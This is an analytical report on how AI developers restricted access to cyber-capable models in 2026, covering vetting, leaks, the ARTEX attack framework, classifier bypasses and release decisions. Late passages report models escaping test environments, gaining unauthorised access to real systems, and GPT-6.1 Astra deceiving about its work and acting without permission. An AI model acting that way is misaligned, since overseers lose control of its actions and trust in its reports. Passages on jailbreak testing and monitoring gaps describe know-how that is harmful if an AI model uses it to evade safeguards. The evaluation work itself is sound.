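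Only the NSA outage has a reported link to flaws that AI helped find. wallstreet-online's *Banken, Flughäfen, Geheimdienste* cites a CBS report linking the outage to PHP updates. The NSA attributed the outage to routine maintenance, which is compatible with that report. But the outage came almost four weeks after the patches, and neither account establishes that haste caused it.

Faulty updates also caused major outages before these programmes existed. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies lost $5.4 billion directly. To show that AI-driven patching has made such failures more common, an evaluator would need to know how often they normally occur, which update caused each new one, and whether the company that issued it had shortened its usual testing.

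### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing program that a developer using the name Autumn-27 published in July 2026. A user gives it a target and a goal, and it divides the work among several AI agents. ARTEX has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi (Shivam, *ARTEX explained*, 2026). The developer withdrew it in October after criminals began using it, but copies still circulate.

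The FBI has traced attacks with ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, back to at least August. The attacks include the theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions and the compromise of a backup service, which gave attackers access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common in the attackers' copies of ARTEX that the FBI analysed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026).

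Kiến Thức's *Hacker dùng AI miễn phí nhắm vào ngân hàng Đông Nam Á* reports that CrowdStrike linked an attack on South Korean financial institutions to ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude. Several Claude models are public, and none of these accounts identifies a restricted one. On present evidence, the attackers misused public and rival models.

*Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that Microsoft found Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX, but found no new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told ABC News that such tools do what human hackers do, only faster and against more targets (WOKV's *What is ARTEX*). Restricting Mythos Preview could have made little difference to these attacks, because cheap models were good enough. The restriction may still have kept a stronger model from the same attackers.

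That protection was shrinking by September. Willison quotes an Anthropic test in which the openly available GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. A rise in advanced attacks after that could therefore mean the head start had ended, even if the access controls had worked.

### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

Daniel Stenberg of curl told Reuters that the flaws AI models find tend to be exotic and hard for attackers to use, which may be one reason so many discoveries have led to so little visible damage. The PHP flaws partly fit this description, since Wiz needed an exceptionally complex chain of steps to show they were exploitable.

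Broader figures give his view less support. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of AI-discovered flaws allow an attacker to run code remotely. By mid-year, VulnCheck knew that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws (1.3%), about the same rate as for flaws in general. VulnCheck also linked 126 CVE records to Anthropic's published list, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws. At the general rate, about two would have been exploited, so the difference is too small to be meaningful.

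Attackers also have little need for new flaws while old ones still work. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws they had detected in their systems from CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*).

Catastrophes are rare in any case, so the absence of one in the eight months after Glasswing's launch is weak evidence that the programme succeeded. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers normally cause a catastrophe with a newly discovered flaw once every ten years on average, and that a successful programme halves that rate while a failed one triples it. The chance of eight months without a catastrophe would be 97% if the programme succeeded and 82% if it failed. Someone who initially put the chance of success at 50% should now raise it only to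 54%. If the programme had failed, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would take about ten years to fall to 5%.

More frequent events provide a better test. In 2025, attackers used 128 flaws per half-year on or before the day each was published, and the next table starts from that rate. The changes under success and failure are hypothetical, and the 95% ranges cover only chance variation.

| Assumption | Expected in six months | Likely range |
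|---|---|---|
| Success: a third fewer | 85 | 67–103 |
| No change | 128 | 106–150 |
| Failure: half as many again | 192 | 165–219 |

If nothing had changed, a count below about 100 or above about 160 would be surprising. A count above about 160 would also be surprising if Glasswing had succeeded. The count for January to June was 116, which is consistent with no change, though Glasswing began only in April. Real attacks also come in clusters, so the true ranges are wider.

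A programme with a few hundred participants could not be expected to achieve a fall of a third across all software. It would be better to compare participants' products with similar products from non-participants, but Mosk's two months of data were not enough for that. An evaluator would also have to count attacks that used public models separately, since a rise in those would not show that the restriction had failed.

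After the PHP disclosure, Anthropic's security chief, whom Business Today names as Clinton, urged the industry to hold out for about 18 months. He expects cheaper AI tools to let developers remove flaws before they release their code. If he is right, exploitation of newly written software should be falling by around spring 2028, even if attackers are still exploiting older programs.

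## Did access stay with vetted users and reach the defenders who needed it?

A few unauthorised people began using Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it, and they still had access two weeks later. Nobody has linked them to an attack. Access for defenders spread more slowly. Anthropic's Project Glasswing grew to about 200 organisations in June, and OpenAI's programme covered 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. Many hospitals, utilities and small firms still lack the staff to use such a model, even if a developer gives them access.

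### Two kinds of vetting error

A developer that vets applicants can admit someone who will misuse the model or refuse a genuine defender. If it tightens the rules to admit fewer misusers, it usually refuses more defenders.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people apply, of whom 990 are defenders and 10 plan to misuse the model. A strict rule requires a job at a well-known security team, while a loose rule requires only an identity document.

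| Rule | Defenders admitted | Defenders refused | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 396 (40%) | 594 | 1 |
| Loose | 891 (90%) | 99 | 5 |
| Loose, with evidence that is hard to fake | 891 (90%) | 99 | 1 |

Replacing the strict rule with the loose one admits 495 more defenders and 4 more attackers, or about 124 defenders for each attacker. The change is worthwhile only if one attacker does less harm with the model than 124 defenders prevent with it. Even if the strict rule is right in April, it could be wrong by November, because once attackers can run a similar model of their own, an attacker who gets through vetting gains little, while a refused defender still loses a useful tool.

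Better evidence can reduce one error without increasing the other, as in the last row. Under Anthropic's current rules for Red Team Access, its tier for offensive testing, an established testing firm can qualify with a single proof, such as recent credit for a CVE record. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ two certified testers and supply a recent document from its client work. A criminal would struggle to fake all of this, but this second route would also exclude an honest firm that two good researchers founded six months ago.

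Before Anthropic introduced the present tiers in October, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* told applicants that the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and offered them an appeal form. Refused applicants can now reapply after seven days. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. To estimate how often each company wrongly refuses or approves applicants, an outsider would need to know how many applicants it refused, how many of those it later approved, and how many approved accounts it closed for misuse.

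### The case for a small first group

A developer that approves a company does not usually vet every employee who will use the model. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 39% with 5,000 people and over 99% with 50,000.

Anthropic's main argument for starting small was that a few organisations maintain software that almost everyone depends on. A Windows patch from Microsoft, for example, protects people who have never used Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic lacked strong safeguards at launch, it also relied heavily on its choice of users. Starting with a small group also gave it time to learn, and it based the June expansion on several weeks of work with partners, maintainers and the US government.

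OpenAI argued in April that advanced capabilities should reach defenders broadly, with more access for users who had earned more trust. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview. But OpenAI took a smaller risk with each person it admitted, because its programme mostly removed refusals from models the public already had.

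The shortage of maintainers seems to be another reason to start small, because more people searching for flaws will send more reports to the same volunteers. This reason does not apply to companies that search their own code, because they have engineers who can fix it. Anthropic could probably have admitted more software makers in April without adding much to the volunteers' work, though each new member would have added another place where access could leak.

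### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

The best-documented containment failure became public on 21 April, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since launch day. According to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026), Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access, but the claim that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity rests mainly on the source's word.

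*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic confirmed it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had detected no breach beyond the vendor's systems. None of Glasswing's participants appears to have been responsible, so stricter vetting of participants would not have prevented the leak. Anthropic also had to control access at the suppliers that help it develop its models.

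The reports describe people using the model, not copying its parameters, so Anthropic could in principle revoke their access. Anthropic does not appear to have published the result of its investigation or said when the access ended.

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the participating companies probably had access. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the group with access small, though this leak came through a contractor. Lindner also inferred that China must already have got in, which is a guess. If a few hobbyists got in, a capable intelligence service might well have too, but no published evidence shows that one did.

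This episode counts against Glasswing under the earlier criteria for control of access. Unauthorised people used the model for two weeks, and the public learned of it from a journalist's source. The harm may still have been slight, since a programme can fail at containment without causing any attacks.

As of early December, there appear to be no publicly confirmed cases of a Glasswing participant using Mythos Preview to attack someone, or of criminals taking over a participant's account. That is mildly reassuring, but such cases are hard to detect, and a company that discovers one has reasons to keep it quiet.

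Both companies have tightened the security they require of users. Since June, OpenAI has required stronger account protection from individuals who use its most permissive models. Anthropic's Defense Access tier requires a second login factor and access keys that members replace at least every seven days. From 15 December it will also require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived keys. The higher tiers add background checks and company-controlled devices. These rules should make stolen passwords less useful and insiders easier to identify. However, organisations only have to attest that they follow the rules, so an evaluator should find out whether anyone verifies compliance.

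Anthropic has also strengthened its own systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort in which Anthropic reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and, among other steps, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model parameters. The effort began in early April, so it was probably not a response to Bloomberg's report. Anthropic does not say whether the effort covered the vendor's systems.

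### Why a count of breaches depends on monitoring

A company can report only the misuse it detects. Suppose one programme has 20 sessions of misuse in a year. It reviews 10% of all sessions and recognises half of the misuse it reviews, so it would detect one case on average. A second programme has 5 sessions of misuse, but it reviews every session and recognises 80% of the misuse, so it would detect four on average. The second programme would then report four times as much misuse as the first, although it had a quarter as much. The first would have about a 36% chance of detecting none.

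In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic checked its own security tests for accidents. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In September it added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no more.

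The public count rose from zero to four because Anthropic looked harder, not because its models had become more dangerous over the summer. These were accidents during authorised tests, so they should not be counted as customer misuse, but a count of misuse also depends on how thorough the search is. Anthropic said in August that it had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had missed problems mainly in tests that outside organisations ran.

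Since then, Anthropic has asked organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate their test systems, state clearly what the model may do, and stop any run that goes beyond those limits. At the end of August, nearly five months into Glasswing, it was still developing similar practices for partners using Mythos 5, which also ran without cyber safeguards.

Monitoring also varies between customers. Some organisations are exempt from Anthropic's usual data retention when they use the models internally. The company plans to give more customers similar privacy while keeping oversight. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards combine zero data retention with automated monitoring. Published misuse figures would be much easier to interpret if they included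 the share of sessions under each kind of monitoring.

Even complete monitoring can miss an intruder who does nothing suspicious. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the group with unauthorized access in April asked for simple things, such as websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. A classifier for dangerous requests would probably not flag these. To catch such a group, a developer also has to check who is using the model and whether that person should have an account.

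### How membership grew

On 2 June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries to join Glasswing's roughly 50 initial partners. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, which the first group had largely lacked. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

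Anthropic did not publish a full list, but RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries* names Samsung, SK Hynix, SK Telecom, the login company Okta, NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Some of them may not have had the model in June, because every new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* describes ENISA's terms as still under negotiation.

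The healthcare and water organisations that got access to the model are probably large operators and suppliers, not ordinary hospitals and town waterworks. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, and few individual hospitals or local utilities operate on that scale.

The next table gives the main published totals, which count different things.

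| Date | Programme | Published total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Project Glasswing | About 50 | Initial partners |
| April 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber | Thousands of individuals, hundreds of teams | OpenAI's planned expansion |
| June 2026 | Project Glasswing | About 200 | Initial partners and newly invited organisations |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Daybreak | Thousands of defenders in 2,000 organisations and workspaces | Approved users |
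| September 2026 | Google's Fairwind | More than 650 | Partners at launch |

OpenAI's September figure comes from its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). One organisation may have several workspaces, so the 2,000 workspaces represent at most 2,000 organisations. The total also combines the ordinary defensive tier with the more permissive one, so it does not show how many people could use the strongest models. None of the totals measures how often members used their access or what they fixed.

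These numbers are small compared with Anthropic's own estimate of the need. It wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably require the most advanced tools. If the number were 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would be 0.1% of them.

Developers can also help defenders without letting them instruct the model. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argued that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can steer the model towards an attack. A product that returns only a suggested patch or a security alert is much less useful to that user. Business customers can now have Mythos 5 scan their code through Claude Security, and Anthropic is working with security companies to build the model into their products.

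This approach eases the trade-off between the two vetting errors because a clinic can benefit without passing the checks for direct access. It suits routine tasks best, since a researcher can't pursue an unusual idea through a product that returns only a list of patches. Somebody also still has to review each patch before using it. By May, Anthropic had already used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers received findings without needing access.

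### Who was left out

Independent researchers waited six months for a way to access the newer Mythos models, and some had already moved to other companies' products. Since October, they have been able to apply for Defense Access, which covers checking and validating flaws. Anthropic reserves exploit development for Red Team Access, which only organisations can join, so some skilled individuals can't do work that an employee of an approved company can.

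Volunteer maintainers could seek access from the start through Anthropic's separate open-source scheme, and Glasswing included open-source foundations. But these formal routes did not always lead to access, as Daniel Stenberg of curl found. Maintainers can now apply for Defense Access as individuals, though access does not give them the time to use the tool.

Small firms can apply too, but the higher tiers require an enterprise or developer account and security controls that a firm of five people may not have. Price is another barrier. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Their memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends that the US government also secure access to cheaper models, because defenders with many systems would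 need to run the models constantly.

The same memo points out that federal agencies seemed less involved than technology companies. Governments write software for their own use, which commercial suppliers and open-source maintainers have no reason to examine. Only the government can organise repairs to that code, so even a perfect partnership with Microsoft and Google would not fix it.

Foreign public bodies have had uneven access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview before launch, but Muncaster cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute before the model's release in September. Liam Byrne, a British MP, objected that the country could not lead on AI security if its institute could not test the most advanced models before release. A regulator without early access must rely on the developer's account of the danger when it advises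 banks and hospitals.

Access outside the United States also depends partly on the US government. The government helps review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, and it has used an export-control directive to order the suspension of all access to Mythos 5. A power company abroad that builds its defences around such a model could therefore lose it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct.

The exclusion of companies under Chinese or Russian control is the easiest to defend on security grounds. China's disclosure rules might require a Chinese member to report newly found vulnerabilities to a government ministry. But the exclusion also reduces protection for people around the world who use Chinese phones, cameras and routers. A vetted outsider could look for flaws in these products and report them to the manufacturers without giving those companies access to the model. The ministry would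 still learn of each flaw, though by then the manufacturer could be working on a repair.

### Access without staff or money

Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, argue that controlled access buys time but does not provide a plan for using it. Their article in Lawfare, a legal and security outlet, focuses on "trailing-edge organizations" such as hospitals, utilities and port authorities. These hold sensitive data or run essential systems, but they have old equipment and can't match a bank's pay for security staff. They used to get by partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, but cheaper attacks remove that protection.

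A hospital that receives a capable model still needs someone to connect it to the hospital's systems, judge its findings and decide which repairs are urgent. Installing a patch may mean switching off equipment that doctors use all day. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt therefore want tools that recommend other protections when an operator can't patch, such as isolating a vulnerable machine from the rest of the network. Without such tools, a programme that produces many patches could leave the hospital with more unpatched flaws that attackers know about.

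Ee and Kraprayoon propose a government-backed effort with three stages. Officials would first decide which services and shared software need help most urgently. Developers, security companies and national laboratories would then adapt general models into tools for particular settings and test those tools on digital copies of real control systems. Finally, engineers would work inside organisations that can't install the tools on their own. One US programme is spending more than $40 million on automated tools for finding and patching flaws in hospitals, which gives some idea of the cost for a single sector.

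Neither article measures how much access helped smaller members, and because Kraprayoon co-wrote both, they don't independently support each other. Still, the contrast between Mozilla's quick repairs and the backlog at volunteer projects fits their argument. Mozilla also controlled its own code, but money and staff helped it use that control.

OpenAI now makes a similar argument. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. A water utility can use the credit to scan old code, but not to hire an engineer to fix it.

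The practical help is smaller but addresses the problem more directly. OpenAI has begun a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports state and local governments, public hospitals and utilities. The pilot gives an initial group access to the models, guided training and help with repairs. If the organisers also tracked similar utilities that received only the credits, they could measure how many more flaws the trained group fixed.

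## What do later release decisions reveal?

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released a public model that was about as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. The release does not show that the restriction had worked, because a developer may widen access for reasons that outsiders cannot easily tell apart: defenders have repaired enough software, its safeguards have improved, rivals already sell something similar, or it wants the revenue.

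### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What was known in June |
|---|---|---|
| The head start had done its work | Users had installed fixes for most of the serious flaws that participants found | In late May, Anthropic knew of patches for 97 of its 1,596 open-source reports |
| Safeguards had improved | Outside testers could not bypass them, even with methods that worked on older models | Testers had found no general bypass, but one team had made progress towards one |
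| Rivals had caught up | Attackers could already get the same capability elsewhere | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was close on network attacks but well behind on browser exploits |
| Commercial pressure had won | The developer released the model before meeting its own condition, or weakened the condition | Anthropic had just filed to sell shares to the public |

Anthropic said its safeguards were the reason for the public release. In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company felt more confident in its guardrails. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a share offering just over a week earlier. That timing is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because companies prepare both model releases and share offerings for months, and serious misuse shortly before a share sale would be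 expensive. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks called the release partly competitive, but he was judging from outside Anthropic.

A release condition stated in advance is better evidence than any of this, because the developer can't choose its reasons afterwards. Anthropic had a loose one. At the June launch, it recalled having said in April that it hoped to offer models of this level to everyone once it had safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse. The condition did not mention patches, so Anthropic could meet it while most of the flaws it had reported were still unpatched. It also had no threshold and no outside judge. On 2 June, Anthropic was still saying that no developer had strong enough safeguards, but seven days later it declared its own robust enough. The last tests may have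 finished that week, but Anthropic credited months of work and pointed to no new result.

A more useful condition would show why the developer widened access. For example, using invented numbers, a developer could promise to do so when any of these happens: 80% of the serious flaws it has reported have had a patch for 30 days, three outside teams have each searched for a general bypass for 500 hours without finding one, or an open-weight model has matched the restricted one on a named test. An evaluator could then check which of these had happened. If none had, the release would suggest commercial pressure.

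### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5 and to Glasswing participants as Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5's safeguard classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to collect the model's answers to train a rival model. When a classifier detects one, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told.

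According to The Decoder, Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, compared with 40% for Opus 4.8. If the classifiers worked, the public got the new model's skill at programming and research but not the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict the previous model. An evaluator should therefore establish what a developer has released before asking why it did so.

Boehm welcomed the launch, arguing that a capability held by only 200 organisations does little for the industry and that everyone could now use the model to check their own code. Users could not yet do this in June, because the classifiers also blocked requests to find vulnerabilities.

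Anthropic had tested the classifiers through an outside bug bounty, which produced no "universal jailbreak" (a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour) in more than 1,000 hours. Another outside partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, and Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used 30 publicly known bypass methods. The UK AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing. After the launch, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly tried longer exploitation tasks, and the model passed every turn to Opus 4.8, according to Information Age's *Anthropic releases 'Mythos-level' chatbot to public*. Charles Guillemet of the security company Ledger told the same outlet that such safeguards have repeatedly failed against even lazy attackers. The tests give his view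 little support for simple requests, but they don't show what a patient attacker could do in a month.

### Suspended after three days

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from its Fable and Mythos models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the Commerce Department used national security export controls to impose the ban. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

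Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws. It objected to recalling a commercial product over a narrow bypass.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

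Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company said researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, had tried both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

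The order also covered Mythos 5, although the problem that reportedly prompted it was a way round Fable 5's safeguards. That bypass was irrelevant to Mythos 5, whose users already had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, but defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 still lost access for at least two weeks. An evaluator who looked only at the dates might conclude that the controlled-access programme had failed in June, although the reported bypass concerned the public version.

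### The test of added capability

Anthropic's main reply was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, because weaker models could do the same things. It tested other models on the flaws in the Amazon report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified all of them. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration.

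The reasoning applies to any bypass, leak or release. An evaluator first records which tasks an attacker could complete with the model, then tries the same tasks with the best tools the attacker could use without it. The added capability consists of the tasks that only the new model completes.

In a hypothetical example, a public model can complete 30 of 100 attack tasks, and a restricted model can complete those 30 and 40 more. One bypass of the restricted model unlocks 20 tasks that the public model can already complete, so it adds nothing. Another also unlocks 20 tasks, but adds 15 that the public model can't complete. Both bypasses have a success rate of 20%, so the evaluator has to compare individual tasks as well as scores.

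Anthropic's use of the test has several weaknesses. It covered only what the Amazon researchers had shown, and a technique that gave them minor findings might produce more serious ones for someone else. The comparison is also fair only if the other models, unlike the small models in AISLE's April test, got no extra hints. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have safeguards, and their developers can withdraw the models, so an open-weight model would be a better baseline for what an attacker can count on. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on sale.

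A developer that uses this argument to excuse a bypass should also apply it to its own controlled-access rules.

### Grading a bypass, and the price of blocking

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates each bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could learn of it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's comparison was fair. A shared scale could stop governments and companies from treating every bypass as an emergency, though the companies writing this one also sell the models it would be used to judge.

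Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers block more than they need to. They block plainly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and requests that could come from either attackers or defenders, such as one to find vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and it says the bypasses reported by the end of June reached only minor cases in or near the margin.

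The safeguards also block many harmless requests. At launch, they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, which could mean up to 50,000 interventions in a million sessions. If 100 of those million sessions were malicious (an invented number) and the classifiers caught every one, 99.8% of the 50,000 interventions would still have affected people doing nothing wrong. The classifier that Anthropic added to end the suspension made this worse by flagging more routine coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected it to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

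Customers complained about the interventions. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of them. Anthropic cut cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session with Fable 5.1 at the start of September.

Part of that cut came from a rule change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the public could now use the model to find vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. Penetration testing and scanning compiled programs also remained off limits. The new rule fits the evidence on rivals, since Mythos Preview's lead had been clearest in building exploits and many other models could already find flaws. Anthropic gave a different reason, which was that finding flaws is defensive work that makes software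 safer. Both reasons may be right, and the change also addressed complaints from paying customers.

Fewer blocked requests can mean that a classifier has become more accurate or that the developer has decided to allow more. To tell which, an evaluator would run the old and new safeguards on the same sets of harmless and harmful requests. If the new version blocks fewer harmless requests and just as many harmful ones, it is more accurate.

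### The June executive order

A week before the Fable 5 launch, President Trump signed an order that gives the government a role in release decisions. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

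The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. But ten days after the order, the government used its separate power over exports to stop distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The framework was not due until the start of August. When officials briefed selected companies that month, basic questions were still open, including how long a review would take (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

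The order makes release dates harder to interpret. If a developer waits 30 days before admitting its partners, the delay may reflect a government review rather than the developer's safeguards. The order also hurts defenders, because if a rival will catch up on a certain date regardless, a 30-day review shortens the partners' head start by 30 days.

### OpenAI's delay, release and retreat

On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its coming model Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the top level in its safety framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI set a clearer condition in advance than Anthropic did, because a named capability level triggers a duty, but OpenAI still decides whether its own safeguards are good enough.

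OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, also cited July's break-in at Hugging Face by models the company was testing. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused one kind of training on models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI gave something up by delaying while Anthropic publicly insisted that it had no need to slow down, so the delay is better evidence of real concern about cyber risk than a statement would be.

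The delay was also short. On 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly and confirmed that it had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI justified the release by citing stronger resistance to bypasses and closer monitoring, not progress in patching. A "Critical" rating therefore does not keep a model from the public if the developer trusts its safeguards.

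A later test gives some idea of what those safeguards block. On RemoteExploitBench, the restricted GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra refused them all, even with Daybreak Blue access (ANI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026)). However, refusing a plain request is easier than withstanding a determined attempt to get around the refusal.

At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The reasons OpenAI gave concerned the model's alignment rather than its hacking ability, although Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) could suggest the latter. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what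 it had and had not done, and sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had made the model more persistent at difficult tasks and had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

Such faults are more dangerous in a model that can break into computers, so cyber risk may have made them a greater concern. But the decision is not evidence for or against vetting users, because a model can exceed its instructions even when the user is honest. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

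On the day in November that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in its Daybreak Red tier, it also opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in that tier, CNA reports. Anthropic had likewise let all Mythos Preview users move to Mythos 5 when it launched Fable 5. If a company always restricts its newest model most tightly and relaxes the rules for the previous one, access to any given skill widens according to its release schedule, whether or not defenders have finished their repairs.

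### Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and the shrinking difference

Anthropic released its most recent pair of models on 9 November. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Combined with the earlier 60% cut, this would leave about 16 blocks for every 100 in the summer, though Anthropic measured the two cuts on different sets of products.

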